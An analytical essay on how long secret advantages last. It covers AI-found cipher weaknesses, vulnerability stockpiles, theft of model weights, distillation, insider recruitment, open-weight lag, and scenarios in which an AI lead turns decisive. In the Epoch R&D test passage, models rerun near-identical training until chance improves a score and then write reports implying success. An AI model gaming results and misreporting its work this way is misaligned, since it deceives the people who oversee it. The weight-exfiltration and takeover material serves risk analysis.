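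On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to new encryption, and said that AI companies had reported weaknesses in ciphers now in use. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the ciphers, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was at risk (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

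RSA, named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the public-key method that Cocks found first. Elliptic-curve methods serve the same purpose using points on a curve. Nearly every secure web connection depends on one or the other.

### Why a broken cipher takes years to replace

A company acting alone can patch a flaw in one of its programs. Replacing a public-key method is much harder, because both ends of a connection must use the same method. New browsers therefore support the old method for years so that they can still reach old servers, much as the M4 Enigma had a setting that let it exchange messages with three-rotor machines.

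Governments already had a reason to begin this work, because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve methods, though nobody has yet built one. NIST, the US standards agency, has spent almost a decade choosing post-quantum replacements, and researchers broke several of the candidates during that time. The joint statement says that the newly found weaknesses do not affect the algorithms NIST has adopted.

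The target dates roughly show how long the change takes. Kelley (2026), in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that the recent forecast had been 2029. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that the American and British authorities aim to finish by the start of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Most organizations will probably need longer than these two companies, which know exactly what the weaknesses are and employ excellent engineers.

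The replacements could also turn out to be weak. Several depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Kelley mentions four new Anthropic papers with techniques for such problems, but adds that they do not show that any post-quantum algorithm is broken. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organizations should therefore judge their readiness by how easily they can swap one algorithm for another.

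A government that found such a break and kept it secret might therefore have years of access. It would still lose that access eventually, because its rivals are already changing their encryption for another reason, as the German navy was before 1942.

Messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded would stay exposed. A browser and a server first use a public-key method to agree on a key, then encrypt the data with that key and a cipher such as AES. An eavesdropper with a recording of the whole connection can later break the opening exchange, recover the key and read everything else, even though AES itself is sound. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, just as the US Army kept copies of the Soviet telegrams.

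Suppose a codebreaker can use a break from 2028, and a foreign ministry finishes changing its encryption at the start of 2031. For three years the codebreaker can read the ministry's new messages. After that he still has his recordings. If a message from 2026 needed to stay secret until 2036, he could read it for the last eight of those ten years. (A break in a signature scheme such as HAWK is less harmful in this respect, because forging a signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it.)

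### Does AI make such secrets last longer?

AI probably shortens the life of a secret flaw. Defenders can search their own software with the same kind of model, and people who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses in internet cryptography within months, whereas outsiders took about sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis after IBM found it.

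Public hints may also help more than they used to. When Anthropic first had Mythos Preview work on AES, the model wrote that there was nothing easy to find, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to keep going. Anyone who now tries the same on RSA knows that a weakness probably exists. OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with such attacks, but these safeguards don't cover other developers' models. The Chinese company MiniMax, for example, has published its own work on practical codebreaking with an internal model.

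Whether defenders benefit may depend on how much they spend. Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them, because models in AISI's April tests did better the more computing they used. A browser maker can afford this, but the volunteers behind a small open-source project probably can't.

Secret advantages could last longer because people find software flaws faster than they fix them. Anthropic wanted the flaws it found to be fixed, but after five months maintainers had fixed fewer than one in a hundred. An agency that kept its findings secret could expect even slower repairs, at least until others found the same flaws.

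Such an agency also does not need any particular flaw to remain usable. If it finds *F* flaws a year and loses each one at a yearly rate λ, its stock settles at *F* ÷ λ, where losses match discoveries. In a hypothetical example, an agency that finds ten flaws a year and loses them at a rate of 0.5 will have about twenty. If AI doubles the loss rate to 1.0 but raises discoveries to fifty a year, the stock grows to fifty, although the average flaw lasts half as long.

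An agency is more likely to lose access to a target if its attack needs several flaws at once, as Stuxnet may have, and less likely if it has spare ones. If any one of five flaws is enough to get into a target's network, and each has a half-life of one year, the chance of losing all five within a year is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵), assuming the losses are independent. Often they are not. For example, a defender who runs a good model over a whole program may remove many flaws at once, as Mozilla did in April.

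So AI probably shortens the life of individual flaws in software whose makers search it thoroughly and update it automatically. For old equipment and projects with few staff, it seems more likely to lengthen an attacker's access, at least while flaws take longer to fix than to find. A cipher break combines both effects, because its discoverer may be the only one who knows it for just a few months, but everyone who knows it can use it for years.

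The most useful data for judging which effect is larger would be how many of the same flaws different models find. Suppose one developer's model finds 100 serious flaws in a program, another's finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second model found 40 per cent of the first model's flaws, so its 80 are presumably about 40 per cent of all the serious flaws, giving a total of about 200. Repairing every flaw on both lists would remove 140 and leave about 60. If the lists had only four flaws in common, the same reasoning would give a total of 2,000, and an attacker's secret flaw would very likely survive the repairs. Models with similar training may find the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so researchers should compare models that are as different as possible.

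They would also need to know when each flaw was found, when the maker patched it and when most users had installed the patch. Records of real attacks could show how old flaws are when attackers use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they separately found weaknesses in ciphers, but not whether they found the same ones, which is an important fact they could disclose.

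## A secret lead in the AI models themselves

A secret software flaw stops working when the target repairs it, but nobody can disable a rival's better AI model by changing their own systems. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) released figures that Anthropic had previously kept private, showing that the company had a stronger model than any it had published. Rivals then knew about the model, but it worked as well as before. A codebreaking agency that announced its success in this way could have lost its access within weeks.

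Rivals can still end such a lead, but only by getting the same ability. They can steal the model, hire people who know how to build it, train their own model on its answers, or repeat the research. The owner still has a working model and loses only its monopoly, whereas Hut 8 lost the ability to read U-boat messages in 1942.

### Stealing the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model. The thief needs powerful computers to run it but does not have to repeat the training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours, or about six months if the owner limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed. Such a limit is a useful defence against hackers, but not against somebody who can carry a drive out of the building.

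RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
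| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A secret lead that mattered to governments would attract the attackers in the last two rows. Anthropic evidently thinks its own security needs work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He added that no security incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

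Two incidents in October 2026 came close to the leading companies' secrets, but neither is known to have exposed weights. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under twelve hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, said that no weights or source code had been exposed, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. It is a little reassuring that the weights were kept elsewhere, but a state agency with a year to try might have reached them.

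In the other incident, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

The best-known court case also concerns an insider. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing designs for the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. According to the indictment, he pasted text from company files into a note-taking program on his laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Like Walker, he was allowed to see what he copied, and Google would have found nothing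 missing if it had checked an inventory of its files.

Walker's key lists soon expired, but stolen weights keep working, and the owner cannot cancel them. They do become outdated, though. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on the company's version of a general index of AI ability, and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November. A thief who took Fable 5's weights in June would briefly have had the best public model in the world but, without the knowledge to improve it, would have been 9.5 points behind by November.

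### What staff know

That knowledge is harder to guard than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that improve models. These insights are scattered across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a recorder in a conference room could matter even without access to a server. RAND counts 44 ways to attack such insights, compared with 38 for weights, but thinks the problem is manageable and that many companies may already take the simpler precautions.

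Staff also carry insights to rivals openly, by changing jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law does forbid them to take documents. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A lawsuit may recover files, but an engineer will still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save a rival months of work.

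Foreign intelligence services could also recruit AI workers who have doubts about their work. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in a CIA journal, Thomas Mulligan (2026) advises American case officers that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it. He says some would respond to an appeal to help the West beat China, but others think that rivalry is trivial compared with the danger AI poses to everyone, and would want to hear that the United States will develop it carefully. Mulligan is writing about foreigners the CIA might recruit, but another country's officers could make much the same appeal to an unhappy engineer in San Francisco. Walker spied for money, and a company can check for debts. It is harder to screen out people with sincere doubts about their work, and a company that did so might lose its most careful staff.

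Insights have probably become more valuable relative to hardware. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan says that better algorithms now account for most of the improvement. If so, a rival who learned the methods could build a comparable model with less equipment than people had assumed. Kaplan adds that computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, so a rival with the methods but few chips would struggle to produce the next improvement.

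### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, perhaps discarding any that fail a check, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights or learns how its rival trained them. The method is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

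On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

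Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, because American companies have an interest in attributing their Chinese competitors' success to copying, and because DeepSeek and others have published original methods that American researchers use. But millions of answers from a better model very likely helped.

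Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, so secrecy protects a lead best when a company keeps its model to itself. The company then earns nothing from customers who would have paid for the model, though it can still use it in its own research. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, research inside the company has high Stealth and a public release has low Stealth, but a release immediately brings in much more money.

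### What public releases show

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how quickly others catch up with the leaders. For each major model with downloadable weights, he counted the days since a public closed model first reached its score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, about level with Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

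Other measurements differ. On Epoch AI's own index of ability, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a much larger gap on tests with private questions than on public ones. This is probably because developers can prepare for public tests, or because the questions were in their models' training data, so figures based on public tests may understate the gap.

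| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | About 6 months |
| Open-weight models on average, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
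| Open-weight models, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Amodei's impression is that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

The table's measurements exclude models that companies have kept secret, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Kaplan's figures show that Anthropic did so. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, its unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The September model was better than Fable 5.2, which customers got in November. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's public models are usually two to three months behind its internal ones.

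If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's index, with 174.6, it would be 4.8 points behind the best public model and 11.7 behind the best unreleased one. Anthropic's public models improved by about 1.9 points a month between June and November, and at that pace 11.7 points would take six months. The unreleased models improved faster, gaining 10.5 points between August and November. So the real lead in early December was probably between a little over three months and six months, and in points it was more than twice as large as outsiders could have seen.

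Even the leading companies cannot be sure who is ahead. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is better than its public ones as measured by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Anthropic does not know how that model would score on its index. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so its figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Even within one company, the model with the lower loss can be the weaker one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index to o3's 149, because o3 had gone through much more of the later training. A spy who obtained only the loss figures could therefore have reported GPT-4.5 as the stronger model.

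### Can AI rediscover a secret training method?

A rival who cannot steal or copy a method may find it independently, as Diffie and Hellman did with public-key cryptography. If AI models could do the same, secret methods would not stay exclusive for long. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested almost exactly this ability in two models that were near the frontier in mid-2026.

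The researchers chose a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Humans had published it too late to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a good existing method to beat, but no internet access. The model had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy older methods that the model already knew. After allowing for the extra time, the researchers credited it with 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved about 2 per cent in the full results (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*), which the shorter account treats as no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, then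 wrote reports that implied they had succeeded, so a company using them would have had to check everything.

Newer models had probably read about the technique in training, and they still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the technique from memory without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad experiments. This suggests that a stolen idea may be worth less than it seems, since the buyer also needs people who can make it work. (GCHQ's mathematicians had a similar experience with Ellis's proposal, though theirs was missing the method altogether.)

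However, the test is only weak evidence that a secret method would last. It covered one technique, and it showed only that two models could not do this research alone in 2026. A real rival would have human researchers working with the models, far more computing time, and probably some gossip about what the leader was doing. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

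### Could a lead become decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a lead of a few months in AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as one large enough to let the holder dominate the world completely. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI went from roughly human ability to something vastly greater within days or weeks, a leader with that head start would complete the change before the next project had properly begun it, and could then prevent that project from catching up. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it together.

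Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the argument to slower change in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). When technology advances faster, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress. If a rival stays three months behind while AI makes research ten times as fast for both sides, those three months represent as much progress as two and a half years do now. A modern army would have a fairly small advantage over one with equipment three months older, and a much larger one over an army with equipment decades older.

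*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) gives a more detailed scenario. A company keeps its best models internal and uses them to speed up its own research. Chinese agents steal the weights of one model, which narrows the lead, but China stays behind because it has fewer chips. The scenario shows one way these events could unfold, but it cannot show that they will.

But the follower's research speeds up too. In the three-month example, the rival has the leader's present technology by the following spring. The leader has to do something irreversible before then, and factories, weapons and armies take time to build even with excellent designs. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, longer than any lead in the table above, and did not come close to dominating the world. It had few bombs at first and was not willing to use them for that purpose. Fuchs and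 other spies also helped to end the monopoly sooner. Bostrom would say that a far more capable AI is unlike a few bombs because it could plan and build for its owner, which is a fair answer if the AI is that far ahead.

The main disagreement is over whether AI can greatly speed up its own development, as the argument requires. The evidence so far is mixed. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026. Gains in general ability did not speed up as much. Epoch's test suggests that models cannot yet do the research alone, but they could still speed it up considerably by writing code and running experiments for human researchers.

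Anthropic let METR look inside the company to judge how much this was happening. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, but the cuts prevent outsiders from checking the evidence that matters most to this dispute.

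Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a decisive lead. The threat of sabotage can restrain a project only if rivals can see what the project is doing. A completely secret lead might escape sabotage, but a rival that suspected a lead and could not measure it might attack a project that was nowhere near a decisive one.

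Some people who worry about a decisive lead also doubt that anyone's lead is long enough to use safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks that making advanced AI very safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He would rather pause and negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he described his company's six-week delay as very substantial in such a close race.

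At the current pace of AI progress, a lead of three to six months is valuable but very unlikely to be decisive. The lead could become decisive if the leader's AI made its research many times faster while the follower's AI did not, and nobody outside the companies can yet tell how close that is.

### Fewer people, but a file

A company can involve far fewer people in a secret model than in a public one, because it does not have to tell customers, write manuals or give outside testers access. In Grimes's model of leaks, a secret is less likely to get out when fewer people know it. But the benefit is limited, because a thief can steal the weights without help from anyone who knows the secret.

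In an invented example, a thousand employees know how a company trains its best model, which adds 0.30 a year to the hazard rate, and possible theft by outside hackers adds another 0.20. The total of 0.50 gives the secret a half-life of 1.4 years. If the company limits the knowledge to a hundred people, the employees' share of the hazard rate falls to 0.03. The half-life would rise to 23 years if leaks were the only danger, but with the risk of hacking included, it rises only to 3.0 years. Beyond that point, the company would do better to spend its money on protecting its computers.

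Limiting who knows about the work also slows the research that maintains the lead. Researchers who cannot discuss one another's results will repeat failed experiments, and the model is most useful if many of them can use it. Arlington Hall faced the same problem in 1949, when its supervisors told it to separate its teams only as far as the work allowed.

Outside scrutiny can make a secret lead harder to keep, because each evaluator given access is one more person who could leak. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the public cannot see what happens inside these companies, and that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access its own risk teams have. But a few dozen evaluators add little to the risk of leaks from a workforce of thousands, and they may be the only outsiders able to notice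 that a company is hiding a dangerous model.

### Renewing a lead

Codebreakers could sometimes recover an advantage, as Hut 8 did in December 1942, but they had to wait for the rival to give them another opening. A company with a better model can add to its lead through its own research. Let *g* be the leader's rate of progress and *h* the rival's own, and let copying of every kind close a fraction *c* of the remaining gap each month. The gap then settles where new progress balances copying:

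gap = (*g* − *h*) ÷ *c*

Let one unit be the progress the rival makes in a month without copying, so *h* is 1. If the leader makes 1.5 units of progress a month and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap settles at 5 units. The leader passed the rival's present level 3.3 months ago (5 ÷ 1.5), which is the kind of lag Raschka measures. If AI then doubles both sides' research speed, the gap grows to 10 units, but the lag is still 3.3 months (10 ÷ 3). Kokotajlo's argument depends on this difference, because someone who measures only the lag in months can miss a growing gap in ability.

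Theft has a lasting effect only if it continues. If the rival steals the latest weights once and learns enough from them to work at the same level, the gap falls to zero, but with the original figures it is back to about 2.3 units six months later. A permanent source inside the company does more harm because it raises *c*. If copying closes a quarter of the gap each month, the gap never gets above 2 units. The owner should therefore worry more about somebody like Walker, who delivers material every few months, than about a single burglary.

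So far, the leaders seem to have renewed their lead about as fast as it decayed. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the leaders at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Ergo 175. These are only the major releases, but the lag has not shrunk steadily across them. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Individual companies' leads have been less secure than the group's, because the leading companies have overtaken one another several times.

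A leader that pauses to improve its security gives up some of its lead to protect the rest. In the example, if the leader made no progress for six weeks, its lead would shrink from 5 units to about 2.9 because the rival would keep working and copying. Anthropic delayed only its next pretraining run and could keep improving its existing models, so it has probably lost less than that.
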